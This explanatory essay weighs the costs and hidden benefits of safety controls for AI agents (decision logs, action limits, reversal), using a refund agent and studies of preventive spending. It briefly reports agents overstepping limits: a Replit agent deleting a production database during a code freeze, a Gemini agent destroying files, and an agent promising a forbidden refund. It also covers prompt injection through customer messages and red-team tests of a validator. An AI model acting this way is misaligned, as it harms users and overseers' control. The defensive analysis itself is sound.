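# Paying for AI agent safety controls before anything has gone wrong

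## What the controls are and what they cost

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Companies use agents to write and run code, change database records, send email and pay out money. The company that trains the underlying model is the developer, and the company that puts an agent to work is the deployer; some companies are both. Either can build controls that record what an agent decided, limit what it may do, and undo what it did. These controls cost money as soon as work on them begins, but most of their benefit appears only when an agent does something wrong. This makes them harder to justify in a budget than product features, whose value a manager can show at once.

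A customer-service agent that issues refunds, for example, reads a customer's message, looks up the order, compares the request with the refund policy, and then either calls a payment tool or passes the case to a person. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a simulated agent of this kind with seven tools and a refund window of 14, 30 or 60 days. The agent should escalate if the window has passed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the customer has already received a refund. The test criteria in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cover mistakes such as refunding more than the customer paid, opening an account based on a name alone, and bending the rules for a customer who pleads or threatens.

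Suppose that the agent confuses two customers whose accounts look alike and refunds the wrong one.

### Decision logs

A decision log is a record of what an agent did, on what information and under whose authority, complete enough for someone else to reconstruct the event. To explain the wrong refund, an investigator needs at least these fields:

- the time of the refund;
- the action with its details: the amount, the order and the account that received the money;
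- the version of the agent, and of the refund policy then in force;
- the authority for the refund, meaning the rule or person that permitted it and the limits of that permission;
- the information the agent used, such as the customer's message and the records it opened;
- the prior state, meaning what the order and payment records contained beforehand.

The log must include the information the agent used, which is needed to tell whether the agent opened the wrong account or the customer gave the wrong name. It must also include the order record's prior state so that someone can restore it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers also log the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

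Most engineering teams already keep traces of what their software does, but these may not be adequate decision logs. A trace is meant to help programmers find faults, so it can omit whatever they don't need for that. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but neither the query nor the data returned. It also proves that if a rule depends on a certain field and no relevant record contains that field, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. For example, if refunds above some amount need approval from Finance and the log has no approval field, nobody can tell from the log whether each of those refunds complied.

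Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, looked for such gaps in one worked example from each of six widely used tracing and message formats. All six recorded the action itself. Three lacked the policy behind it, one lacked the authorisation, two lacked the resulting state and another recorded that state only partly. None exposed the model's reasoning. The examples were hand-made demonstrations classified by one person, so they suggest what the formats tend to leave out but can't establish a failure rate for logs in real use.

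A log fit for evidence also has to be trustworthy, which depends partly on who writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which an agent's chat interface records that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions holds no permission for it. Zhao accepts the confirmation as evidence of a click in an interface, but not as authorisation. In the same case, the agent's log carries valid signatures and lists three emails, although the mail gateway delivered four. Signatures protect existing entries but cannot reveal that an entry was never written. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The refund agent is better placed than most because the payment provider keeps its own ledger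 of the money that moved, although that ledger will not record why it moved.

### Bounded actions

Bounded actions are limits on what an agent may do, enforced outside the model. Permissions determine which tools the agent can call, so it might be allowed to issue refunds but not edit bank details. One cap can limit the size of each refund and another the total the agent pays out in a day. The daily cap matters because an agent could repeat a small mistake all night without reaching the cap on a single refund. Isolation keeps the agent in an environment with no route to systems outside its task. Laboratories rely on it heavily when they train or test agents, since the task itself may be to break into a computer. A person can also approve certain actions before they take effect.

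An instruction in a prompt can make an action less likely, but it can't rule the action out. A deployer can write "never refund more than the customer paid" into the text that the model receives before every conversation, and the model will usually comply. But *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) points out that the model processes this instruction and the customer's message through the same mechanism, with no firm separation between trusted rules and untrusted text. A customer can therefore write a message that works as a new instruction. The model can also make mistakes. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze. Its user had told it to touch nothing, but it still had the means to delete the database.

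Fokou's alternative puts the model in one process and the tools in another, with a validator between them that the model cannot read or alter. To test it, he sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the validator, as though an attacker already controlled the model. The default configuration blocked 98.9 per cent of them. He designed both the system and the attacks, so the result is better evidence for the principle than for how well the system would block other people's attacks.

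In a retail example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), such a gate stops a forbidden refund but not the agent's promise to make it. A customer who paid with a gift card wants the refund on a credit card, which the store's policy forbids. The agent agrees and tells the customer so. A policy layer outside the model then blocks the payment call and returns the reason to the model, but the customer has already read the promise. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a similar task in which a customer demands far more than the agent may offer. A reply is wrong if it promises the refund or claims that Finance has the request, and a spending cap prevents neither statement.

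Caps limit how much money the agent can lose before someone notices. They would not have stopped the refund to the wrong customer either, if the amount was ordinary. A rule that compares the recipient with the owner of the order might have.

### Reversal

A reversal mechanism undoes an agent's action, either by restoring an earlier state or by taking a compensating action, which offsets an effect that can't be erased. A mistaken refund needs both. The system saves a snapshot of the order record before the agent acts. The agent then marks the order as refunded, tells the payment provider to send the money, and emails a confirmation to the wrong customer. A colleague notices the mistake the next morning.

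The order record is easy to restore because the firm can roll it back to the snapshot. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for an exact restoration: the earlier state is recorded in full, whoever is responsible for the action can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. Even then, restoring the whole snapshot can erase later work, such as a correction someone made overnight to the delivery address on the same record. In the paper's file experiments, whole-file restoration destroyed the later work in all eight trials where a second person had edited the file after the agent. A procedure that merged the versions kept later edits to a separate paragraph. When both edits fell on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

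The payment has left the firm's systems, so a snapshot can't reverse it. The firm has to recover the money from one customer and pay the other. It can follow the email with a correction, but the recipient may not read it. The general method is the saga pattern, which database engineers worked out in 1987. It breaks a long transaction into steps, gives each step a compensating step, and runs the compensating steps in reverse order if something fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes several recent systems that adapt the pattern to agents.

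*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by whether and how they can be undone. A reversible action, such as changing the status flag on the order, has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a second action can leave things in an acceptable state, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. An irreversible action has no compensation, or none without unacceptable drawbacks. Both this paper and *Task-State Governance* (2026) classify settled payments as irreversible.

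A firm can usually correct a wrong charge with a refund, because it holds the money and can return it on its own. After a wrong refund, the customer has the money, and the firm needs the customer or a bank to cooperate to get it back. Waghmare and Sufi use a separate class, "hard to recover", for cases that depend on an outside process or on effort without a known limit, and a wrong refund probably belongs there. They also warn that a refund on paper does not prove that the harm was bounded. For example, if a wrong charge overdraws a customer's account, the customer has losses that the refund does not cover.

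Irreversible actions may be common among the tools that agents use. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers. They found that 203 of the tools change something, and judged 115 of those (57 per cent) to be irreversible in their broadest use. These labels are drafts. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, he agreed with 75 and decided that another 67 understated how hard the tool's actions are to undo.

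A firm has to prepare in advance for any agent action it hopes to be able to reverse. Vanlightly lists the usual means, including journals of operations, versioned data and read-only backups, and doubts that the agent should do the repair. He describes a case in which Google's Gemini command-line agent destroyed a user's files by moving them into a folder it had failed to create. The agent then could not restore them because its record of where they were was wrong. Researchers have given recovery little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms that undo outside effects such as payments were rarer still.

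### Building, running and waiting

Each control takes resources to build and run, and adds delay. The last column of the table shows the part of the benefit that can't be seen until an agent does, or tries to do, something it should not.

| Control | Building | Running | Delay | Benefit that needs an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Recording code for each tool; a second record outside the agent's control | Storage, protection, privacy and access rules | Milliseconds per action | Reconstructing a loss and establishing who was responsible |
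| Bounded actions | Permissions, caps and checks in code; an isolated environment | Staff time for approvals; harmless actions blocked by mistake; revising the limits | Milliseconds for an automatic check; minutes or more for a person | Losses that the limits stop or keep small |
| Reversal | Snapshots; a compensating routine for each tool | Snapshot storage, practice restores, fees for each compensation | Time to save the state; any holding period before money leaves | Nearly all of it |

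Logs and caps have some everyday uses as well, such as finding faults, but reversal has few.

Automatic checks add little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, for a system that checks each tool call against policy and writes a signed record. The model itself takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The same system wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, however, warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agent. Both can be right, because fixed rules take little computation, whereas a monitor that is itself a language model has to read much of what the agent reads. Fokou's design sends only doubtful cases to a second model, with a default budget of 100 calls a day. Storage can also become a burden for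 busy agents, and *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) accepts keeping only a sample of full records at high volumes, as long as the system still logs every refusal.

Human approval is a far greater burden. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack. Their strictest main policy would have stopped 1,904 times to ask a person for approval, or about 1.6 times per run, and only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a stop. Requiring approval only for the most severe actions cut the stops to 1,087. But in recorded attacks, that policy would have caught only 9 of 29 harmful actions, while the strict policy would have caught all 29. Eleven of those 29 depend on treating every web page as a possible leak. The runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no person answered the requests, so the study doesn't measure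 how many approvals would have been careless. Fokou expects people who face a flood of requests to start approving by reflex, so his system limits the rate of requests. It also denies any request that nobody answers within five minutes. Zhao would let a person approve a defined batch of actions with a single decision.

The cost of reversing an agent's action depends more on its tools than on the quality of its model. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner does not lower the cost of undoing a settled payment, and that a firm can only change the tools or delay the irreversible step. The refund agent could hold every payment for a few hours, during which cancelling it costs almost nothing, but every customer with a valid claim would also have to wait.

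Nian and colleagues timed the checks, and Waghmare and Sufi counted the interruptions. Neither measurement includes engineering labour, which may well be the largest cost for a small firm. A manager can estimate that labour from salaries and weeks of work. There is no equally standard way to estimate the losses the controls would prevent when the refund agent has not yet paid the wrong customer, so a manager needs some other basis for deciding whether to pay for them in advance.

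## Why the benefit is hard to show before an incident

If a manager sets a daily limit on an AI agent's refunds and a year passes without a large loss, the manager can't tell whether the limit prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway. The benefit is hard to see for four separate reasons. People get little credit for failures that never happened. Serious incidents are too rare for one firm's records to show that a control works. Managers who cut preventive work are rewarded for meeting financial targets long before the cut does any damage. And the team that would have to build a control often doesn't pay for the failures the control would prevent.

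### Credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) tries to explain why companies neglect work that they know would benefit them. It draws on more than a dozen case studies that the two management researchers conducted over ten years in industries including telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars. The title is a remark by an engineer at a car company.

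In their model, the output of a process is the time people spend working multiplied by the process's capability, which is the usable output per hour. Capability rises slowly through training, maintenance and fixing the root causes of defects, and falls slowly as machines wear and procedures go out of date. A manager whose output falls short of a target can have people work longer or faster, which raises output at once but only for as long as the extra effort lasts. The manager can also improve the process, which makes every later hour more productive, but the gains come only after a delay. Simple improvements, such as raising the yield of a single machine, take a few months, while improvements to product development can take several years.

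Production and prevention take time from the same people. Once staff can't work any longer hours, they find time for production by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises immediately because capability has not yet fallen. Repenning and Sterman call this the grace period: a supervisor who puts off maintenance avoids the downtime and expense, and the machines keep running for a while. Then breakdowns increase and output falls short again, so the manager asks for still more hours and staff cut still more maintenance. This cycle is called the capability trap. Escaping it is unpleasant at first because prevention takes hours from production before it saves any.

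Managers are likely to misread this pattern. Suppose a manager demands six more productive hours per person each week. The staff find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and take the other four from training and process improvement. The manager sees the extra output but not where it came from, so he concludes that the staff had been slacking and overestimates the effect of his pressure by a factor of three. When the team's capability falls months later, he sees no link to his earlier decision and blames the staff again. Staff make this mistake more likely by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's defects would be found first.

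Companies reward people who rescue a late project or get a broken line running. Those people become senior managers and promote others who work the same way, which perpetuates the habit.

A team that ships the refund agent without compensating routines also gets a grace period. It launches earlier, the agent works, and the first months' figures don't show that the firm has no reliable way to recover a mistaken payment. If the agent later pays the wrong customers, the firm will thank the engineer who spends the night recovering the money, but an engineer who had built the routine beforehand would have had much less to show at her annual review.

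Repenning and Sterman's best evidence comes from two companies that improved their maintenance. In 1991 DuPont found that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the leading chemical companies, yet had 10 to 15 per cent less uptime. A team there turned a model of maintenance into a game to show staff in a few hours how costs rise before they fall. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants without it. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994, and its maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months. But pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team at Lima also stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which took two weeks and $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Members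 of the team had known how to do it for eight years.

The DuPont comparison is stronger evidence than Lima's figures because it includes plants without the programme, although keener plants may have joined first and might have improved anyway. Lima's figures have no comparison group and come from conference papers and a personal communication about the programme. The programme's success at DuPont didn't secure its funding, and company-wide cost cuts took staff away and limited its spread. Michaels (2025), who ran the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, from 2009 to early 2017, recalls that DuPont later let its safety programme deteriorate while activist shareholders pressed it for higher profits.

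How far the model applies to agents is uncertain. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper on the theory, notes that most of the evidence comes from manufacturing and petrochemicals, and treats the theory's application to other fields as a hypothesis. The benefit is also harder to show for agents if serious losses are rare. Lima's pumps failed hundreds of times a year, so anyone who got through the first six months could soon see the improvement by counting failures. A firm whose agent causes one serious loss in ten years has too few losses to do the same.

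### Statistics

Suppose that a firm has run the refund agent for 1,000 agent-days without an incident. An agent-day is one agent working for one day, so this could be one agent for 1,000 days or ten agents for 100. Call the chance of an incident on any one day p. If the days are independent of each other, the chance of 1,000 clean days in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The highest value of p that the record still allows, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

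(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If one agent runs for 1,000 days, or nearly three years, without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent a day, or about 1.1 incidents a year. This estimate comes from a common shortcut, which divides three by the number of clean days to get the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. By the same rule, a firm that wants to rule out a rate above one incident per agent in ten years needs about 30 agent-years without an incident.

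Even these figures make the record look stronger than it is, because agent-days are not independent. Ten copies of the refund agent share one model, one prompt and one set of tools, so a flaw in any of these affects all ten copies. A hundred days without an incident in spring are weak evidence of how the agent will handle the rush of returns after Christmas. When the developer replaces the model, some of the old record no longer applies.

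It takes far more data to show that a control works. Suppose that 10 per cent of firms without a certain control have a serious incident in a given year, and that the control halves this to 5 per cent. (Both figures are for illustration only.) A researcher wants to compare firms with and without the control, using the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of firm-years needed in each group is

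n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)²

n = 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much the two groups vary by luck, and the divisor is the square of the difference between their incident rates. With 430 firm-years in each group, the researcher would expect about 43 incidents without the control and 21 or 22 with it. If incidents were ten times rarer, and the control cut the yearly rate from 1 per cent to 0.5, each group would need about 4,700 firm-years. The calculation assumes that firms receive the control at random. But a firm that builds good controls is probably careful in other ways too, and a simple comparison would attribute the whole difference in incidents to the controls.

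A single firm can learn little about a control from its own record. Suppose the control cuts the firm's chance of an incident each year from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The firm then has a 90 per cent chance of a year without an incident if it doesn't use the control and a 95 per cent chance if it does, so one such year is only weak evidence that the control works. Suppose a manager initially thinks the control is equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing. After using it for ten years in a row without an incident, she should be only about 63 per cent confident that it halves the risk.

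Firms can partly get around this problem by attacking their own controls, as Fokou did with his validator. For example, a deployer can try to make its own agent refund too much. Such tests measure containment, the share of unsafe attempts that a control stops before they take effect. But the control's value also depends on how often unsafe attempts will occur in real use and what each would cost, which the tests can't show.

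Counting near misses also helps, since they happen more often than incidents. If half the firms without the control had a near miss each year, and the control reduced that to a quarter, about 55 firm-years in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But this works only if near misses and real losses have the same causes and people report near misses consistently. In *Nelson Repenning, PhD ’96*, an MIT Sloan interview about his 2025 book, Repenning describes plants that followed his advice to record near misses more carefully. Their managers were then called in to explain why safety had got so much worse. He says the number of actual incidents tends to fall as such reports increase. A deployer that adds a decision log to its agent could get the same reaction, because the log will reveal mistakes that nobody could see before.

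Repenning also calls safety the easiest thing to cut in a tough year. A manager cuts the training from eighteen hours to twelve, no incident follows, and the accounts look better. By the arithmetic above, the organization will probably go years without an incident even if the cut has doubled the risk.

### Targets

A manager could accept all of this and still cut preventive work because her bonus depends on a target she must meet this quarter. It is easier to study whether managers do this by looking at workplace injuries than at agent failures, because US authorities have collected injury records from many thousands of workplaces.

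Listed companies are under particular pressure to meet stock analysts' earnings forecasts. eBay's share price fell by 22 per cent after it missed a forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), in which the accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel summarise their own study. That study, *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), compared injury rates at companies that had met the forecast or only just beaten it with those at other companies, because the first group is more likely to have strained to reach the forecast. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, "just beaten" meant by no more than two cents, and the data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual workplaces.

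Injury rates were about 12 per cent higher at the companies that met or just beat the forecast. Their median was 4.24 cases per 100 employees, against 3.69 at the rest. Injuries rose both where employees produced more per head and where the company had cut discretionary spending. The second finding is indirect, because companies don't report safety spending separately and Caskey and Ozel had to use a broader category. The link between meeting the forecast and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies that depended on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers therefore seem to protect safety better when others penalise them for neglecting it.

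Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies, for a total of 43,721 yearly observations. In workplaces they could follow over time, a one-standard-deviation increase in the company's debt-to-assets ratio was associated with 5.6 per cent more injuries the following year. They note that this is larger than earlier estimates of the effect of a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

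Debt and injuries might still have a common cause, such as bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a tax holiday let US companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35. In 2007 and 2008 credit became scarce just as some companies had large debts to repay. Throughout the period, swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers could pass to their other businesses. Injuries fell when cash increased and rose when it ran short, by an estimated 8.4 to 11.9 per cent for each standard deviation of cash flow. All three comparisons have flaws. The oil-price comparison rests on 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies, and the companies with debts falling due in the credit crisis already differed from the others. But exposure to the three events barely overlapped,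 so one hidden flaw is unlikely to explain all three results.

These cuts may be bad for shareholders too. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate, although they are cautious about which causes which. They suggest that safety spending is vulnerable to cuts because its returns come slowly and serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to quantify the benefit for investors.

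Companies can neglect safety in good times as well as bad. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines increased when metal prices rose. An hour spent on safety costs more in lost sales when the metal is worth more. Extra cash reduced injuries when it came without a higher metal price. A company whose agents are selling well is in a similar position to a mine when prices are high. It can afford controls, but the engineers who build them aren't adding the features that customers are asking for.

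None of these studies involved AI agents, and workplace injuries are much more familiar than agents' mistakes. If anything, this should make the results more worrying for agent controls. Most workplaces in Cohn and Wardlaw's data reported at least one injury a year, and the law requires employers to record injuries, yet managers under pressure still appear to have let them increase. Detecting the increase took tens of thousands of observations, far more than any of the managers had.

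Governments have a similar problem at elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded relief spending, which comes after a disaster. Increasing it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and contingency planning for hurricanes, had no detectable effect on the vote. The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

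Preparedness was nevertheless the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Since flood defences last for more than one cycle, they put the full value at about $15 per dollar, assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent depreciation a year. These figures are averages, and the next dollar would achieve less if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects.

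The possible reasons for the voters' behaviour complicate the comparison with managers. The study found that voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president began and finished them within one term, so losing credit to a successor doesn't fully explain the result. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief that benefited everyone, such as clearing debris. Part of the result may therefore reflect a preference for receiving money personally, which has no close equivalent when a company sets its budget. A later study of voters, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), attributes opposition to such spending to missing or mistaken information rather than a lack of experience with disasters. This offers some encouragement to a manager with a good case, though she still has to find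 the information to support it.

### Split budgets

A manager with reliable figures may still reject a control that would save the firm money if the savings appear in someone else's budget. The team that ships the refund agent has to spend engineers' time on permissions, logs and compensating routines, and launches later as a result. When the agent refunds the wrong customer, finance writes off the money, customer support answers the angry calls, and the legal department deals with any complaint.

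Suppose, with invented figures, that a check on large refunds costs the product team $40,000 a year and prevents an average of $60,000 a year in losses. The firm gains $20,000 a year overall. But if other departments bear nine-tenths of the losses, the check saves the product team only $6,000 a year, so the team will sensibly decline to pay for it. Better statistics wouldn't change that decision, because the team's figures are already correct.

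Repenning and Sterman found a mild version of this problem in a company that wanted its engineers to build a shared library of reusable designs and software. An engineer who skipped the documentation finished her own project sooner, but made her work harder for others to reuse. The library never became what the company had hoped for. The example is about documentation and comes from one manager's account, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. Cohn and Wardlaw's conversations with safety specialists suggest a similar pattern, in which head office sets the budgets and an individual plant may cut safety spending to meet its cost target for the year.

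The company that can add a safety control may also not be the one that benefits most from it. A developer can make its model harder to manipulate, but the deployer usually loses the money when a customer talks the agent into a refund. In a laboratory that tests agents, isolating them slows the research team, while much of the damage from an escape may fall on outsiders whose systems the agent enters.

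A firm can try to fix the internal split by charging losses to the team that built the agent. This works well for small, frequent mistakes. But for an incident that happens once in ten years, the charge will probably come after the people who skipped the control have moved to other jobs.

### What firms say about their controls

If these four causes are as strong as they look, many firms should be putting agents to work faster than they build controls for them. Deloitte's survey of 3,235 business leaders, conducted in August and September 2025 for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), seems to confirm this. TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges* reports that only 21 per cent of them said their company had a mature model for governing agents. Yet 23 per cent of companies were using agents at least moderately, and 74 per cent planned to within two years.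 Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents but only a few have mature* reports that 84 per cent of the organisations were also increasing their investment in AI.

The sample is large enough that chance alone would move the 21 per cent by only a point or two. Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, the web page for the survey series, describes the respondents as senior leaders, including board members, at organisations "on the leading edge of AI". Ordinary firms may well have done less. Deloitte also advertises its help with agents on that page, so it has a commercial interest in the gap it reports, although this doesn't make the figure wrong.

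The published totals don't even establish that firms with agents lack governance. If every firm that claimed a mature governance model was also among the 23 per cent using agents, about nine in ten users would have one. If having a mature model were unrelated to using agents, about one in five would. The totals are consistent with both cases, which would support quite different conclusions.

Respondents also decided for themselves what "mature" meant. One may have meant a written policy and a committee, another a payment cap that the agent cannot override. A written policy would not have stopped the refund agent from paying the wrong customer. If Repenning and Sterman are right about how thoroughly engineers under pressure hide their shortcuts from their managers, senior leaders are badly placed to know whether they have a working control or only a policy. The true share with working controls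 could easily be below 21 per cent.

Some newer evidence suggests that firms are being cautious. TechTarget also cites a McKinsey survey, released in 2026, in which respondents put security, risk management and governance among the main barriers to expanding their use of AI. Some of them may be holding agents back until the controls are ready. In the same article, Forrester expects companies to postpone a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending to 2027 as finance chiefs demand clearer returns. That could slow the deployment of agents, or companies could cut spending on controls first, as DuPont did with maintenance.

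Surveys of this kind can show that leaders see a gap, but not which of the four causes produced it. They also can't show whether a firm without controls has neglected them or has decided to wait because early spending might be wasted. More specific questions would help, such as whether the firm has restored its records from a backup in a practice run this year, and whether its log names the person who approved each large refund. An outsider could check the answers to these questions, unlike a claim to maturity.

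## Funding controls by the loss they are expected to prevent

If a firm's own record doesn't show what a control is worth, a manager can still estimate its value by treating it as an investment that reduces expected loss. Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over a period such as a year. A control that costs $50,000 a year and lowers the expected loss by $80,000 is worth buying, even if nothing would have gone wrong this year without it.

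The best argument for this method is that it splits a question nobody can answer directly into parts that different people can work on. The product team knows how many refunds the agent will handle, finance can say what a wrong refund costs, and engineers can test how many wrong refunds the control stops. The firm may have to guess how often the agent will attempt a wrong refund, but it can then check how much the decision depends on that guess. The method can also show that a control wastes money, which gives a finance director some reason to trust it when it supports funding one.

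### From a pilot to full volume

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, applies the method to an invented refund agent. His formula for the expected annual loss is

L = N × q × (1 − d) × l

N is the number of refunds the agent handles in a year, and q is the share that are unsafe attempts, through either the agent's error or a customer's fraud. The control's containment, d, is the share of unsafe attempts it stops before any money leaves, and l is the loss from each one that escapes. In the scenario, 1 per cent of refunds are unsafe, each escape costs $200, and the firm will tolerate an expected loss of $300,000 a year. Its staff can review 600 refunds a day before payment, and they catch 85 per cent of the unsafe ones they review.

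The firm begins with a pilot of 300 refunds a day, or 109,500 a year. With no control at all, the expected loss is 109,500 × 0.01 × $200 = $219,000, which is already within the limit. The firm then proposes to expand to 1,644 refunds a day, or 600,060 a year, and the expected loss without a control rises to $1,200,120. To bring that down to $300,000, the firm needs containment of

d = 1 − 300,000 ÷ 1,200,120 ≈ 0.75

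The reviewers can't provide it because they see only 600 of the 1,644 refunds, or 36.5 per cent. They catch 85 per cent of the unsafe refunds they see, so containment is 31 per cent and the expected loss is $827,820.

The pilot would not have revealed this, because at 300 refunds a day the firm meets its limit whether or not the control works. The reviewers also have time to check every refund at that volume, so they contain 85 per cent of unsafe attempts and hold the expected loss to $32,850. When the firm expands, volume rises about five and a half times but the expected loss rises 25 times, because the number of reviewers stays the same. The reviewers can keep the loss within the limit up to about 920 refunds a day. At 1,644 refunds a day, the firm would need 1,451 reviews a day to stay within the limit, nearly two and a half times its present capacity. If it required a reviewer to approve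 every refund but added no staff, the queue would grow by 1,044 refunds each day.

Srivastava ties each piece of evidence to the conditions in which the firm gathered it. Results from an agent whose refunds a person approves never count towards letting it issue refunds without approval. Results at a low volume count at a higher volume only if the firm has stated and tested its reasons for expecting the control to work as well at that volume.

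### What one review is worth

The same figures give the value of having a person review one refund chosen at random. There is a 1 per cent chance that the refund is unsafe, an escape would cost $200, and the reviewer has an 85 per cent chance of catching it:

0.01 × $200 × 0.85 = $1.70

At a wage of $30 an hour, $1.70 buys less than three and a half minutes of a reviewer's time. In the scenario a review costs $1.80, so the firm loses ten cents on each one. Over a year it spends $394,200 on reviews that prevent $372,300 of losses. Reviews also reduce the agent's savings, which Srivastava assumes are $4 per refund compared with a manual process, but only $2 when a person has to look at the case. Once the lost savings are included, random review leaves the firm $459,900 a year worse off than having no control.

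Human review can still pay if the reviewers look at the right cases. If a cheap automated check picks out a group of refunds of which one in ten is unsafe, reviewing one of those is worth $17. So is reviewing a $2,000 refund with the usual 1 per cent risk, if the whole amount would be lost. Srivastava compares several designs, all measured against the manual process:

| Control | Control cost per year | Expected loss remaining | Net value per year | Within the $300,000 limit? |
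|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,200,120 | $1,200,120 | No |
| People review 600 refunds a day at random | $394,200 | $827,820 | $740,220 | No |
| People approve every refund; the agent handles only 600 a day | $394,200 | $65,700 | −$21,900 | Yes |
| Automated checks; people review what these flag | $42,568 | $333,033 | $2,009,787 | No |
| The same checks, with 1,400 refunds a day | $36,250 | $283,605 | $1,711,497 | Yes |
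| The same checks, with a $100 limit on refunds | $42,568 | $166,517 | $1,576,244 | Yes |

(The two equal figures in the first row are a coincidence of the inputs: the agent saves $2.4 million and wrong refunds cost half of that.)

Automated checks with human follow-up are by far the best value, preventing about $867,000 of losses for $42,568. But they leave the expected loss 11 per cent above the firm's $300,000 limit, and the cheapest listed way to meet the limit is to handle fewer refunds. That would reduce net value by about $298,000 a year, even after counting the roughly $49,000 of expected loss it removes. A firm that cared only about its average profit would not do this, so the limit must reflect some other concern, such as harm to customers or the fear that the estimates are wrong. The firm should be able to explain what that concern is.

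The table also shows how much better checks would be worth to the firm. The checks catch 85 per cent of unsafe attempts before passing them to a person, and the design would meet the limit at just over 88 per cent. The firm would otherwise have to turn away 244 refunds a day, so it would still benefit if it paid roughly $330,000 a year for the extra three percentage points.

### How much to spend

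The table compares controls that someone has already designed. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) consider the more general problem of how much a firm should spend to prevent a loss of a given size. Their model is about protecting a set of information, such as a customer list, but they note that it could apply to other assets.

In their model t is the chance that an attack occurs, λ is the loss if it succeeds, and v is the chance that it succeeds when the firm spends nothing more on security. They write L for t × λ, so the expected loss without further spending is vL. Spending z dollars lowers the attacker's chance of success from v to S(z, v), which they call the security breach function. The expected net benefit is then

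[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

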